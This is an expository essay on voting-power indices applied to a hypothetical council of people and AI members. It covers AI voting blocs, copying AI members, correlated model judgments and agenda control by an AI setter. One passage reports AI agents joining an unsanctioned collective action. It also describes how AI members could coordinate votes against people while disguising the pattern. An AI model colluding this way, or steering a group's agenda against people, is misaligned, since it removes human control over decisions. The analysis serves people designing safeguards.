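To find the Banzhaf measure for a member i of a group of n, one goes through all 2^(n−1) ways in which the other members could vote, and counts those in which the proposal passes if i supports it and fails if i doesn't:

B_i = (number of coalitions of the others that become decisive only when i joins) / 2^(n−1)

If every coalition is equally likely, as when each member tosses a fair coin, B_i is the probability that i is pivotal. These probabilities seldom add up to one, so many authors divide each by their total to get a Banzhaf share. (The definition that Kakimura and Terai use has 2^n underneath, which halves every B_i and leaves the shares alone.)

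For the Shapley–Shubik index, one imagines the members joining a coalition one at a time. At some point the coalition becomes decisive, and the member who has just joined is pivotal for that order. There are n! orders, all equally likely:

SS_i = (number of orders in which i is pivotal) / n!

Each order has exactly one pivotal member, so the members' Shapley–Shubik values always add up to one. The index is also a sum over the coalitions in the Banzhaf count, where a coalition of s other members contributes s!(n−s−1)!/n!. Both indices count the same events, but Shapley–Shubik gives more weight to those in which the coalition is very small or very large.

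### 49 votes with the power of one

Suppose a person, X, has 50 votes, an AI system, Y, has 49, and another person, Z, has one. A proposal needs 51 votes to pass. X can pass it with either Y or Z, but Y and Z together have only 50 votes, so they cannot pass it without X.

| Member | Votes | Pivotal in | Banzhaf share | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (person) | 50 | 3 of 4 cases | 3/5 | 2/3 |
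| Y (AI system) | 49 | 1 of 4 cases | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Z (person) | 1 | 1 of 4 cases | 1/5 | 1/6 |

Y is pivotal only when X votes yes and Z votes no, and Z only when X votes yes and Y votes no. Of the six possible orders, Y is pivotal only in XYZ and Z only in XZY. The AI system's other 48 votes do not increase its power under this rule.

A voting body can mistakenly give a member a vote that never changes the result. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) describes a case from the Council of Ministers of what became the European Union, where a proposal needed 12 of 17 votes from 1958 to 1972. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the others had cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because their weights were all even. Luxembourg would still have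 been on the winning side in 32 of the 64 possible combinations of votes, by luck alone, compared with 42 for France.

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist trained in mathematics, used this comparison to define voting power in 1946. A member's probability of being on the winning side is one half plus half of B_i, so doubling the excess over one half gives B_i, the probability of being pivotal. Readers largely forgot his work. According to Felsenthal and Machover's *Voting Power Measurement* (2004), Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published their index in 1954, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented parts of Penrose's work starting in 1965.

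### The council with nine independent votes

In the nine-member council, a member is pivotal when exactly four of the other eight support a proposal. The eight can vote in 256 ways, and 70 of these have exactly four in favour, so each person and each AI member has a 70/256 probability of being pivotal, or about 27 per cent. In the original council of five, the probability was 6/16, or 37.5 per cent. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each of the nine members 1/9, so the five people hold 5/9 of the total.

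This result looks much better for the people than the coalition counts did, since only one of the 126 minimal coalitions consists entirely of people. The results differ because the all-human coalition shows what people can pass if every AI member votes no, while the index averages over cases in which each AI member is equally likely to vote yes or no. Of the 70 cases in which a given person is pivotal, only one has the other four people and no AI members voting yes. In the other 69, the person needs at least one AI vote to pass the proposal, but the index counts all 70 cases equally because it measures the effect of one vote at a time.

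A third calculation, more relevant to the people as a group, measures how often the result matches the majority vote of the five people. If all nine members vote independently and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, this happens in 201 of 256 cases, or 79 per cent. When the people split three to two, the larger side wins 69 per cent of the time, because it needs only two of the four AI votes. In the original council, the majority of the people always won.

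The rules from the earlier sections give different values:

| Rule | Each person pivotal | Each AI member pivotal | People's Banzhaf share | All-human minimal coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original council, 3 of 5 | 37.5% | – | 100% | 10 |
| 5 of 9 | 27.3% | 27.3% | 56% | 1 |
| 5 of 9, including 3 people | 32.4% | 13.7% | 75% | 1 |
| People have 2 votes, AI members 1; 8 of 14 | 32.8% | 15.6% | 72% | 5 |
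| All 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 56% | 0 |

Requiring three human votes halves the power of each AI member, but it mainly helps people to block proposals. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed measuring a member's power to prevent action by how often the member is pivotal among proposals that pass. He measured the power to initiate action by how often the member is pivotal among proposals that fail. Under plain majority rule in the council, both are 27.3 per cent. With the requirement, a person's power to prevent action rises to 41.3 per cent, while the power to initiate it falls to 26.7 per cent. Giving people double votes instead raises both, to 38.9 and 28.4 per cent. Under unanimity each member can always prevent action, but is pivotal in only one of the 511 ways a proposal can fail.

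The 2008 paper *Power Indices and Minimal Winning Coalitions* shows how to calculate both indices from the list of minimal winning coalitions alone. Reducing that list to a count, or to the number of all-human coalitions, discards most of the information needed to calculate the indices. Nine members can form 512 coalitions, which are easy to list, but thirty can form more than a billion. For weighted votes, Kakimura and Terai offer a faster method that works well unless the quota is extremely large.

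### Independent voters and similar voters

The mathematician Philip Straffin interpreted the gap between 27 per cent and 1/9 in 1977. Suppose each proposal has a general appeal, p, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and one, and every member votes for it with probability p. Some proposals then attract nearly everyone and others nearly no one. Among the other eight council members, every number of yes votes from zero to eight is equally likely, so the probability of exactly four is 1/9, which is the Shapley–Shubik value. If each member instead has an independent p, close votes are more common and the probability of exactly four is 70/256, which is the Banzhaf probability.

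The right index for a group therefore depends partly on how similar its members are. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) uses Shapley–Shubik because its authors expect governments to have similar preferences, which makes each country's support more likely when others are in favour. Felsenthal and Machover object that Straffin's assumption treats voters as identical clones, which adds a claim about behaviour to the voting rule. That objection is persuasive for assessing a constitution before knowing who will serve under it. It is less persuasive for a council that knows its AI members came from one supplier, although the similarity may hold only among those four, not all nine members.

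### Influence over a decision and a share of a prize

Shapley and Shubik derived their index from the theory of games in which players bargain over how to divide a fixed payoff, not from the probability of changing a result. On that reading, 1/9 is each member's expected share of a prize that the winning side divides. Felsenthal and Machover call this P-power, for "prize", and call influence over whether a proposal passes I-power. They argue that much of the criticism of power indices comes from confusing the two.

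Looking only at members' shares can miss a loss of influence that affects all of them. Three voters can each expect a third of a prize under either majority rule or unanimity, since nothing distinguishes them. But each is pivotal half the time under majority rule and only a quarter of the time under unanimity. Similarly, moving the nine-member council from majority rule to unanimity leaves everyone's Shapley–Shubik value at 1/9 but cuts each member's probability of being pivotal from 70/256 to 1/256.

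A member's share of power can also fall while their influence rises. Suppose three people who must all agree to pass a proposal add an AI system as a fourth voter, but still require only three votes. Each person's Banzhaf share falls from a third to a quarter, but their probability of being pivotal rises from 25 to 37.5 per cent, because a person can now pass a proposal with the AI system and just one of the others. A falling human share is therefore weak evidence that people have lost influence.

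Adding up members' influence also doesn't reliably give their influence as a group. The five people's probabilities in the council sum to 137 per cent, and no probability can exceed 100 per cent. In the 1958 Council of Ministers, the values for France, Germany and Belgium add up to 0.8125, but Felsenthal and Machover calculate that the three would have had a power of 0.75 if they had always voted together. Saying that people hold 5/9 of the power in the mixed council makes sense for shares of a prize, but it doesn't measure the five people's combined influence, because they could settle every question if they always agreed.

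Most council decisions look more like I-power. If the council approves a hospital, everyone in the town gets it, including people whose representatives voted against it. Coleman made this point against the Shapley–Shubik index, but allowed exceptions such as a party convention, where the winning candidate has rewards to distribute to supporters. Secret ballots also make the prize reading harder to apply, because nobody can check whether members kept their side of a bargain.

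The story about members joining in a random order doesn't support the prize reading either. *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) points out that there is no reason for the member who completes a majority to get all the credit, or for the order to matter. Shapley and Shubik described the random orders as "just a convenient conceptual device". Felsenthal and Machover, in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (2000), think later writers ignored this warning. They consider the index's mathematical defence stronger than its story, but doubt that anyone can define P-power consistently, because there is no accepted theory of bargaining among more than two players.

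A little evidence from practice also supports the Banzhaf index. Felsenthal and Machover cite a study by Dennis Leech of companies with a few very large shareholders and many tiny ones, in which Banzhaf matched experts' judgments of the large shareholders' power much better than Shapley–Shubik did. But the study covers only one kind of body, and its ownership pattern is very different from that of a council with equal votes.

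### Preferences and unlikely coalitions

The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argued that power indices are not useful for studying the European Union because they leave out what governments want and how proposals reach a vote. As an extreme case, suppose that X in the earlier example always refuses to vote with the AI system. Then X and Z form the only coalition that can pass anything, and each is pivotal in it. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) adapts the Banzhaf share to groups in which some coalitions cannot form. Under this method, X and Z would each have half the power and Y would have none, even though each member would have the same number of votes as before.

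Less extreme preferences can also affect voting power. *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* (2013) notes that members often don't vote independently, and suggests versions of both indices for members who vote independently but favour some choices over others. If each AI member in the council independently supports 90 per cent of proposals, while the people remain evenly split on average, a person is pivotal in about 13 per cent of votes and an AI member in about 20 per cent. Proposals usually pass whatever one person does, because so many AI members vote in favour. An index based on coin tosses would not show the fall in the people's influence or the gap between the two kinds of member.

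Felsenthal and Machover concede that such an index doesn't measure actual power on a known question. They defend it as a measure of what the rule alone gives each member, which they call a priori power. In their view, someone designing a constitution should ignore the current members' opinions, much as people are equal before the law whatever their wealth. The index also provides a baseline, because if a member is pivotal far more often than it predicts, something besides the rule is responsible. They argue that nobody can predict issues or alliances over the long run, so treating every possible split of the members as equally likely is the best available estimate.

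The economist Max Albert held that ignorance never justifies assuming equal probabilities. Felsenthal and Machover reply that this assumption causes contradictions when there are infinitely many possibilities, but is safe for a finite list such as the 512 ways in which nine members can vote. Their reply shows that the assumption is consistent, but not that forecasts based on it will be accurate.

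The long-run argument seems weaker for AI members than for governments. Before admitting an AI system, a council could record its votes on a thousand past proposals, which would be impractical with most human candidates. Ignoring those results would make sense when choosing a voting rule meant to outlast the system, but not when predicting next year's decisions. The test would lose much of its value if the supplier later changed the system.

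Once a group has a record of real votes, researchers can also use it to study how often a member's vote changes the result. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015), a study of delegated voting in Germany's Pirate Party, uses both theoretical indices and measures based on the voting history.

A more recent paper, *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2026), takes preferences into account without treating power as a prediction of who wins. It holds the other members' preferences fixed and varies only those of the member whose power is being measured. If the four AI members and one person support a proposal, it passes however any other person votes, so that person can bring about only one outcome. If the four AI members support it and four people oppose it, the fifth person can bring about either outcome. Averaging over all the ways the others could vote, with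 each equally likely, gives the Banzhaf measure again.

Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler objected to an earlier measure of power based on preferences. They argued that power is an ability and so should depend only on the rules. Basteck and Lojkine answer that their measure still reflects a member's ability, because they ask what would happen if that member wanted something else. For a council whose AI members have known voting habits, their measure is a sensible addition to the a priori index, though it requires good information about every member's preferences.

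### Power that comes from resources

Being pivotal is only one idea of power. In *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026) discuss it alongside measures of an actor's position in a network, the concentration of ownership, and the flow of influence through chains of companies. A company that supplies an AI member may rank high on any of these other measures without having a vote on the council.

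*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index that would cover some of this. It starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's account of power as a relation in which one actor affects what another does. For each pair of actors, the index would record the resources the more powerful one can draw on, its means of using them, which of the other's actions it can affect, how much it changes the likelihood of those actions, and the costs to both sides. A technology company, for example, can use its data, money and computing power to fund university research and so influence what academics study.

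They suggest starting with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. The index leaves out AI systems because it concerns power among human actors. In the council, it would include the company that supplies the four AI members but not the members themselves, whereas the voting indices give each AI member a value and the supplier none.

Anyone who knows the council's voting rule can calculate 70/256, and two people who accept the same assumption will get the same answer. A composite index, however, requires choices about which resources to include and how to compare them. Kim and colleagues recommend repeated, anonymous surveys of experts to settle these choices, and warn against trying to reduce an actor's power over everyone else to a single number. They have not yet measured anything with their proposed framework, so they base their judgment that the technology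 sector is gaining power over the other groups on trends such as private investment and the spread of capable models.

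## AI systems that vote alike, and how to count copies

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the council's nine members vote independently. That is doubtful for the four AI members, especially if they all run on the same model. Suppose they form a bloc, meaning they always vote the same way, while the five people still decide independently. The council then works like a group of six in which one member has four votes and the others have one each.

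The bloc can pass a proposal with the support of any one person, and it can block any proposal that the five people do not all support. It is pivotal whenever between one and four people are in favour, which covers 30 of the 32 ways five people can vote. A person is pivotal only when the other four people all vote the opposite way from the bloc. This happens in 2 of 32 cases, or about 6 per cent, down from 27 per cent when all nine voted independently.

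The Shapley–Shubik index gives a similar result. The bloc is pivotal if it joins anywhere from second to fifth out of six, so its index is 2/3, although it has 4/9 of the votes. Of the council's 126 minimal decisive coalitions, only six can still form: the five people together, and the bloc with any one of them.

The safeguards from the earlier sections reduce the bloc's power by different amounts. For the last column below, we assume that the bloc is equally likely to vote yes or no.

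| Rule | AI bloc pivotal | Each person pivotal | Result matches the people's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 93.8% | 6.3% | 53.1% |
| 5 of 9, including 3 people | 46.9% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
| People have 2 votes, AI members 1; 8 of 14 | 62.5% | 25.0% | 68.8% |

Under plain majority rule, the people's majority gets its way only slightly more than half the time, compared with 79 per cent when the AI members voted independently. With a threshold of three human votes, the bloc is pivotal in 15 of the 32 cases, those in which three or four people are in favour. With double votes for people, the bloc decides only when the people split three to two, for or against.

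The AI bloc has power only because the people disagree. If the five people also vote as a bloc, their five votes decide every proposal and the AI members have no power. Smaller human blocs reduce the AI bloc's power less than one might expect. If three people always vote together, the AI bloc is still pivotal in 75 per cent of cases. If four do, it is pivotal in 50 per cent, and the AI bloc, the human bloc and the fifth person have equal power because any two of them can pass a proposal.

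### One bloc among many small voters

A large assembly or a shareholders' meeting may have one AI bloc and thousands of people with a vote each. Suppose the bloc has a share w of all votes, with w below one half, and a proposal needs half the votes to pass. The bloc decides the result when the small voters' support is too low to pass the proposal without it but high enough to pass it with its help. As a fraction of the small voters, that support must lie between

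(1/2 − w)/(1 − w) and (1/2)/(1 − w).

For a bloc with 20 per cent of the votes, the range runs from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent. Its width is always w/(1 − w), here 25 per cent. When members join in random order, the fraction of small voters who come before the bloc is equally likely to be anything from zero to one. The bloc's Shapley–Shubik index is therefore also w/(1 − w). Shapiro and Shapley proved a general limit theorem of this kind in *Values of Large Games, I* (1978). A bloc with 4/9 of the votes, like the council's, has an index of 2/3 against five people, but would have an index of 4/5 in a very large group.

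The Banzhaf index gives a very different answer because it treats each person's vote as a coin toss. With thousands of people, support almost always lands close to 50 per cent, well inside the range where the bloc decides the outcome, so the bloc decides nearly every vote. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated both indices for a voter with 20 per cent of the votes. The Banzhaf share is 48 per cent against 50 small voters, 74 per cent against 100 and 98 per cent against 200, while the Shapley–Shubik index stays near 25 per cent in all three cases.

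Dennis Leech's work on shareholders, which favoured the Banzhaf index, shows how far it can differ from the Shapley–Shubik index in practice. Leech (2002), in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, calculated both for 444 large British companies. For evidence of real control he relied on expert opinion, including a classic American study that put the dividing line at about 20 per cent of the votes, and London Stock Exchange rules that treated 30 per cent as a controlling stake. At the insurer Sun Life, the largest shareholder had 22 per cent and the next had under 4 per cent. The Shapley–Shubik index gave the largest holder 0.28, and the Banzhaf index gave it at least 0.98. At Liberty, where two shareholders had almost 23 per cent each, the Shapley–Shubik index for the largest holder was only slightly lower, at 0.25, but the Banzhaf index was far lower, at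 between 0.20 and 0.23.

Leech's results suggest that an AI bloc with a fifth of the votes in a mixed group could come close to control if nobody else is organised, and that a second bloc of similar size would remove most of that power. His evidence is less clear about why large shareholders dominate, because he mentions that many fund managers avoided voting as a matter of policy. If half the other shares at Sun Life went unvoted, the largest holder would have about 36 per cent of the votes cast, and would be powerful even if the remaining voters didn't vote independently and at random. AI members are unlikely to miss a meeting, so low human turnout would increase their power in the same way.

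### Alliances given in advance

Treating the AI members as one player gives the bloc's power, but not each member's share of it. In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley–Shubik index to groups with existing alliances, which he called a priori unions. Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025), in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, describe the extended index as bargaining at two levels. The unions first bargain with one another as if each were a single member. The members of each union then divide what it has won, based on what each subset of them could have achieved with the other unions but without the rest of their own union.

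If the four AI members form a union and each person stands alone, the union gets 2/3 of the decision power. The four are interchangeable, so each gets 1/6, up from 1/9 without the union. Each person's share falls from 1/9 to 1/15.

The same method shows why people may find it hard to respond with a union of their own. If four of the five people unite, their union, the AI union and the fifth person each get 1/3, which leaves each of the four with only 1/12. They would like the fifth person to join, because each of the five would then get 1/5 and the AI members nothing. But the fifth person would drop from 1/3 to 1/5. The fifth person still has a reason to stay out if we measure influence over results instead of shares of a prize. They are pivotal in half of all cases outside the human union, but in only 37.5 per cent inside it if the five settle their common position by majority.

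Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues propose a different index for unions. It counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members, because they argue that winners prefer to share the prize with as few others as possible. In the council, each of these coalitions consists of the AI union and one person, and the index splits the prize equally between them. This gives the AI union 1/2, compared with 2/3 on Owen's index and a Banzhaf share of 3/4. An equal split seems generous to the person, since the AI union could replace them with any of four others.

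All these indices require the analyst to specify who is allied with whom, and the results depend heavily on that choice. Owen's model also excludes alliances between part of one union and part of another. If the analyst enters the people as one union and the AI members as another, three people and two AI members can never combine against the rest, although 60 of the council's 126 minimal coalitions have that composition.

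### Splitting one member into several

Conversely, one member can appear as several. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies what happens when a member divides its votes among false identities. In its simplest examples, three members have two votes each, and one of them splits into two identities with one vote each. The table gives the two identities' combined power after the split. Before the split, the member's power was 1/3 on both indices.

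| Votes to pass, out of 6 | Banzhaf share after the split | Shapley–Shubik after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With a quota of six, everyone has a veto, so the member who splits now has two of the four vetoes instead of one of three. With a quota of five, each of the three original members has a veto before the split, but neither of the new identities has one afterward, because the other three voters can reach five without it.

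Splitting a member can lower its power on one index and raise it on the other. If one member has two votes, four others have one each and five votes are needed, splitting the larger member into two one-vote members cuts its combined Shapley–Shubik index from 2/5 to 1/3 but raises its combined Banzhaf share from 5/17 to 1/3.

Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting into two identities can never quite double a member's Shapley–Shubik index, and can at most double its Banzhaf share. The possible loss is larger, since in a group of n members the Shapley–Shubik index can fall to 2/(n + 1) of its former value. When several large members split at once, *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) shows that their combined Shapley–Shubik power cannot exceed twice their share of the votes. The Banzhaf index has no such limit.

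Working out whether a split would be beneficial is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This gives a council little protection against splitting, because the problem is easy when the numbers of votes are small.

These gains and losses arise because the index treats the new identities as separate members. If the two always vote together, they can pass and block exactly what the original member could. Splitting then benefits the member only if somebody hands out money, seats or other rewards according to the index, which is the use Aziz and colleagues have in mind.

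### One member, one vote when members can be copied

Copying an AI member under a rule of "one member, one vote" adds votes, whereas a split leaves the total unchanged. The next table starts with the five people and adds identical copies of one system, which all vote alike. A proposal needs a majority of all members to pass.

| Copies | Votes to pass | Cases in which the copies decide, out of 32 |
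|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 5 | 30 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 |
| 6 | 6 | 32 |

A single copy has the same power as each person. With five copies, the people can't pass anything by themselves, even if they all agree. With six, the copies decide every vote by themselves. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the council counts six copies as six members or as one.

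Existing law has no ready way to count AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, where it is unclear whether the result is one agent or eighteen. The copies start out identical but then develop their own tasks and memories. Conversely, what looks like one agent may combine several models from different companies.

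Each obvious way to count members has a weakness. If every running copy gets a vote, anyone can buy votes by paying for more computers. If every model gets one, a supplier can make a slightly altered version and claim a second vote. Giving each owner one vote prevents both problems, but an owner can set up more companies. Two systems with the same owner may also have been built to give independent opinions.

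Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action of an AI system to a responsible person, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. They propose a legal entity, the "A-corp", that people own and AI systems run. Only actions carrying its digital certificate would count as its own. They expect the systems in charge of an A-corp to share control only with others that have the same goals, since those with different goals might waste its money and computing power.

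The A-corp was designed to settle who is liable for harm, and it would solve only part of the voting problem. A certificate could stop a system from voting twice under one name, but it would not stop one person from owning six A-corps, or six separately owned A-corps from using the same model and reaching the same conclusions. The prediction about shared goals is also theoretical.

A council can avoid much of the difficulty of counting copies by fixing the total number of AI votes in advance. If all its AI systems share one vote, adding copies doesn't give them more votes, however the copies are counted. But systems with really different judgments must share that vote too, so the council needs some evidence of how different they are.

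### How similar AI judgments are

Most available measurements come from forecasting, where researchers can check answers against events. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among AI agents running on the same model. The average correlation was 0.68, where zero means no relation and one means identical errors. It ranged from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2 per cent.

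The study converts the correlation into an effective number of independent forecasters. For N agents with an average correlation ρ, the figures fit the standard formula

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which gives about 1.4 for ten agents. For the council's four AI members it would give 1.3.

A correlation of 0.68 falls short of a perfect bloc. In a rough model that gives this correlation between any two of the four AI members, they vote as one in 68 per cent of decisions and independently in the rest. Each person is then pivotal in about 13 per cent of votes, roughly half as often as if the AI members always voted independently and twice as often as if they always voted as one. The result matches the people's majority about 61 per cent of the time.

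Choosing AI members from different companies may help less than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It lists overlapping training data and similar training on human feedback among the possible causes. Some of the models' answers may also have come from training data that already contained the outcomes.

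However, those numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. The study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome would give them both the same error. Part of the correlation therefore comes from the questions rather than from any particular similarity between the models.

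Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects more broadly that claims of excessive agreement depend on how much agreement one expected. Suppose two models each get 60 easy questions right and a quarter of 40 hard ones, with unrelated errors on the hard ones. Each scores 70 per cent. Someone who ignored difficulty would expect two unrelated models with that score to be both right or both wrong on 58 per cent of questions, but the figure for these two would be 85 per cent. Jo adds that researchers have to infer which questions are hard from the models' mistakes, so the expected agreement depends on which models they include.

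The most useful comparison for the council is between the AI members' votes and the people's votes. If a proposal is plainly good, all nine members may support it, and agreement among the four AI members does the five people no harm. The AI members' agreement matters when the people are divided. Forecasting studies don't measure agreement in those cases, and votes on a hospital or a budget also depend on values, for which there may be no correct answer to check.

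Instructions can also break up a group of identical systems. In the prediction markets, researchers told some agents to bet against the truth, and their errors correlated at −0.33 with those of the honest agents on the same model. Whoever writes the AI members' instructions can therefore influence whether they form a bloc.

### Whether AI members would cooperate against people

AI systems can vote alike because they are similar, without communicating or having a common plan. Deliberate cooperation would be more serious, because the systems could then coordinate their votes, trade support with individual people, and hide the pattern by voting differently on questions that don't matter to them.

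Some evidence suggests that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale without permission. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the research nonprofit METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI joined an unsanctioned collective action. Andrew Hall, who studies the political economy of superintelligence at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was struck by how far the agents put collective efforts above individual goals, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). If AI members of a council behaved like this, requiring each to vote separately would not keep them independent.

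The opposing argument is that intelligence alone doesn't make AI systems act as one. They may have different goals and differ in how well they can coordinate. Agents with different goals often do better by trading and following shared laws than by fighting, even when some are much stronger than others. And if their ability to coordinate improves gradually, people should notice power becoming concentrated while they can still limit it.

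This argument is stronger for systems with different goals than for copies of one system. Its reassurance about gradual change also depends on what people can observe. In the table of copies, adding a sixth copy raises the number of cases the copies decide by only one, from 31 to 32, but it leaves the people unable to stop a proposal. A council watching only the results of its votes could easily miss this loss.

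On the original council, the four AI members cannot win against five united people, so an AI bloc would need at least one human ally to win. The more likely conflict therefore pits the AI members and some of the people against the other people. A person who expects to be in the minority has a reason to welcome the bloc's support, which makes a united human response less likely.

The council could adapt the earlier test on past proposals to look for cooperation. The AI members would vote separately on proposals that had divided people, then vote again after seeing one another's answers. Agreement in the first round would indicate similarity, and a shift towards agreement in the second would indicate that they respond to each other. The test would fail if the AI members had another way to communicate, or if they voted differently once they recognised it as a test.

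## Choosing what the group votes on

So far, proposals have reached the council from outside. Now suppose an AI system without a vote chooses them. This is agenda control, one of Moon and Boudreaux's three pathways. A standard model from research on public budgets helps show how much power agenda control gives. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), one agenda setter makes a proposal, and a majority either accepts it or keeps the status quo.

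### One offer, take it or leave it

The original five people must choose how many millions to spend on a hospital. Person 1 wants to spend 1 million, person 2 wants 2 million, and so on up to person 5. Each person likes an amount less the further it is from their preferred one. The status quo is 0. The AI system makes a single offer and tries to get spending as close to 10 million as it can. A badly written instruction or a supplier's interests could cause it to aim that high.

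If anyone could make proposals, the council would end up at 3, because 3 beats every other level in a majority vote. But the AI system's offer only has to beat 0. People 4 and 5 prefer 6 to 0, and person 3 is indifferent between the two. If person 3 votes for 6, it passes by three votes to two. If not, the system can offer slightly less than 6. All five people would rather have 5 than 6, but none of them can propose it.

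The result depends heavily on the status quo.

| Status quo | Result with open proposals | Result with the AI system's single offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |

The further the status quo is below 3, the more spending the system can get, because person 3 will accept a higher level to escape the status quo. When the status quo is 3 or above, no majority wants more spending, so the system does best by proposing nothing. At a status quo of 4, for example, three people would like to cut spending to 3, but the system doesn't put that cut to a vote.

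School budgets in Oregon provide some evidence for this. Before 1987, districts whose voters rejected a proposed levy often had to fall back on very low spending, or none. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited the districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

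Coalition counts don't capture any of this, as an earlier section explained. Human thresholds of up to three votes don't either, because 6 passes with three human votes and no AI votes. Adding the system to every coalition records its presence, but the resulting list of coalitions is the same whether the status quo is 0, when the system doubles spending, or 3, when it can't change anything. The list is also the same if the system wants 3 and so offers what the majority would have chosen anyway.

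Agenda control and votes can also reinforce each other. Suppose the council has admitted its four AI members, who also want 10.

| Who votes | Anyone can propose | An AI system makes one offer |
|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 6 |
| Five people and four AI members | 5 | 10 |

In the last case, the four AI members need only one more vote, and person 5 is indifferent between 0 and 10. Requiring three human votes would bring the result back down to 6, because person 3 would again have to agree. This requirement offsets the AI members' votes but does not limit agenda control.

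### Choosing the order of votes

A setter can have power even if every option gets a vote. In an earlier example, two people ranked three options in the order C, A, B, one ranked them A, B, C, and two ranked them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose the council votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third.

| First vote | Result if people are myopic | Result if people are farsighted |
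|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | B |
| B against C | A | C |
| C against A | B | A |

Myopic people vote for whichever of the two options they prefer, so the option that enters last always wins. Farsighted people vote based on the final result. If the first vote is A against B, they know that A would lose to C in the second vote and B would beat C, so they treat the first vote as a choice between C and B. The setter can still get any of the three options, but needs a different order to do it.

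In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a much more general result. His theorem is usually stated for a group that decides by majority on two or more amounts at once, such as spending on a hospital and on schools, where each member prefers combinations closer to their own favourite. If every combination loses to some other one, a setter can lead the group from any combination to any other through a series of majority votes. The group may end up with a combination that every member likes less than the one it started with.

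McKelvey's theorem requires that every combination lose to some other one. This is usually true, because a combination is unbeaten only if the members' favourites balance in a very particular way. The setter also needs sole control of proposals, knowledge of the members' preferences, enough votes to complete the route, and members who vote on each proposal without looking ahead. The theorem doesn't apply when the hospital budget is the only issue, because 3 is unbeaten. Once spending reaches 6, further votes cannot raise it.

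### Voters who look ahead

Myopia is the condition that seems least likely to hold in an experienced council. Later research concluded that farsighted voters can restrain a setter, but it generally assumed that the setter fixes the whole list of proposals in advance. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, let the setter choose each proposal after seeing the previous result. Their main example has three voters, but it also works with the five people on the council:

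| People | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | D, A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, D, A |
| 4 and 5 | C, D, A, B |

The AI system ranks the options A, B, C, D. The status quo is D. The council holds three votes, and the winner of each becomes the status quo for the next. All five people prefer D to A, yet the council eventually chooses A.

The explanation starts with the last vote, when the system will propose its favourite among the options that can beat the status quo: C if the status quo is D, B if it is C, and A if it is B. In the first vote, the system proposes C. If C passes, the two remaining votes lead to B and then A. If C fails, they lead from D to C and then B. The first vote is therefore effectively a choice between A and B, and four of the five people prefer A. The later votes are effectively the same choice, and the same four people win them.

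People 1 and 2 like D best, but voting against C would not keep D in place. The council could keep D by refusing all three proposals, but people 3, 4 and 5 prefer C to D, so they would accept C in the last vote, and everybody knows this. If the system had to fix its proposals in advance, the best it could get from farsighted people would be B.

Ali and colleagues prove that a setter who can hold enough rounds of voting always gets its favourite option if the choice is "manipulable", meaning that for every other option, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. If the list of options is finite and nobody's ranking has ties, the number of rounds needed is at most one less than the number of options.

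The hospital budget is not manipulable, because no majority prefers a higher level to 6, but the system could combine the hospital with other questions, including ones the council has already settled. Ali and colleagues show that choices involving three or more amounts are almost always manipulable when members prefer points closer to their favourites. Money payments make any choice manipulable under majority rule, and three votes are then enough. (Payments also give proposers an advantage in dividing gains, which the next section covers.) A rule limiting each proposal to a single question would therefore protect the council more than it might seem to.

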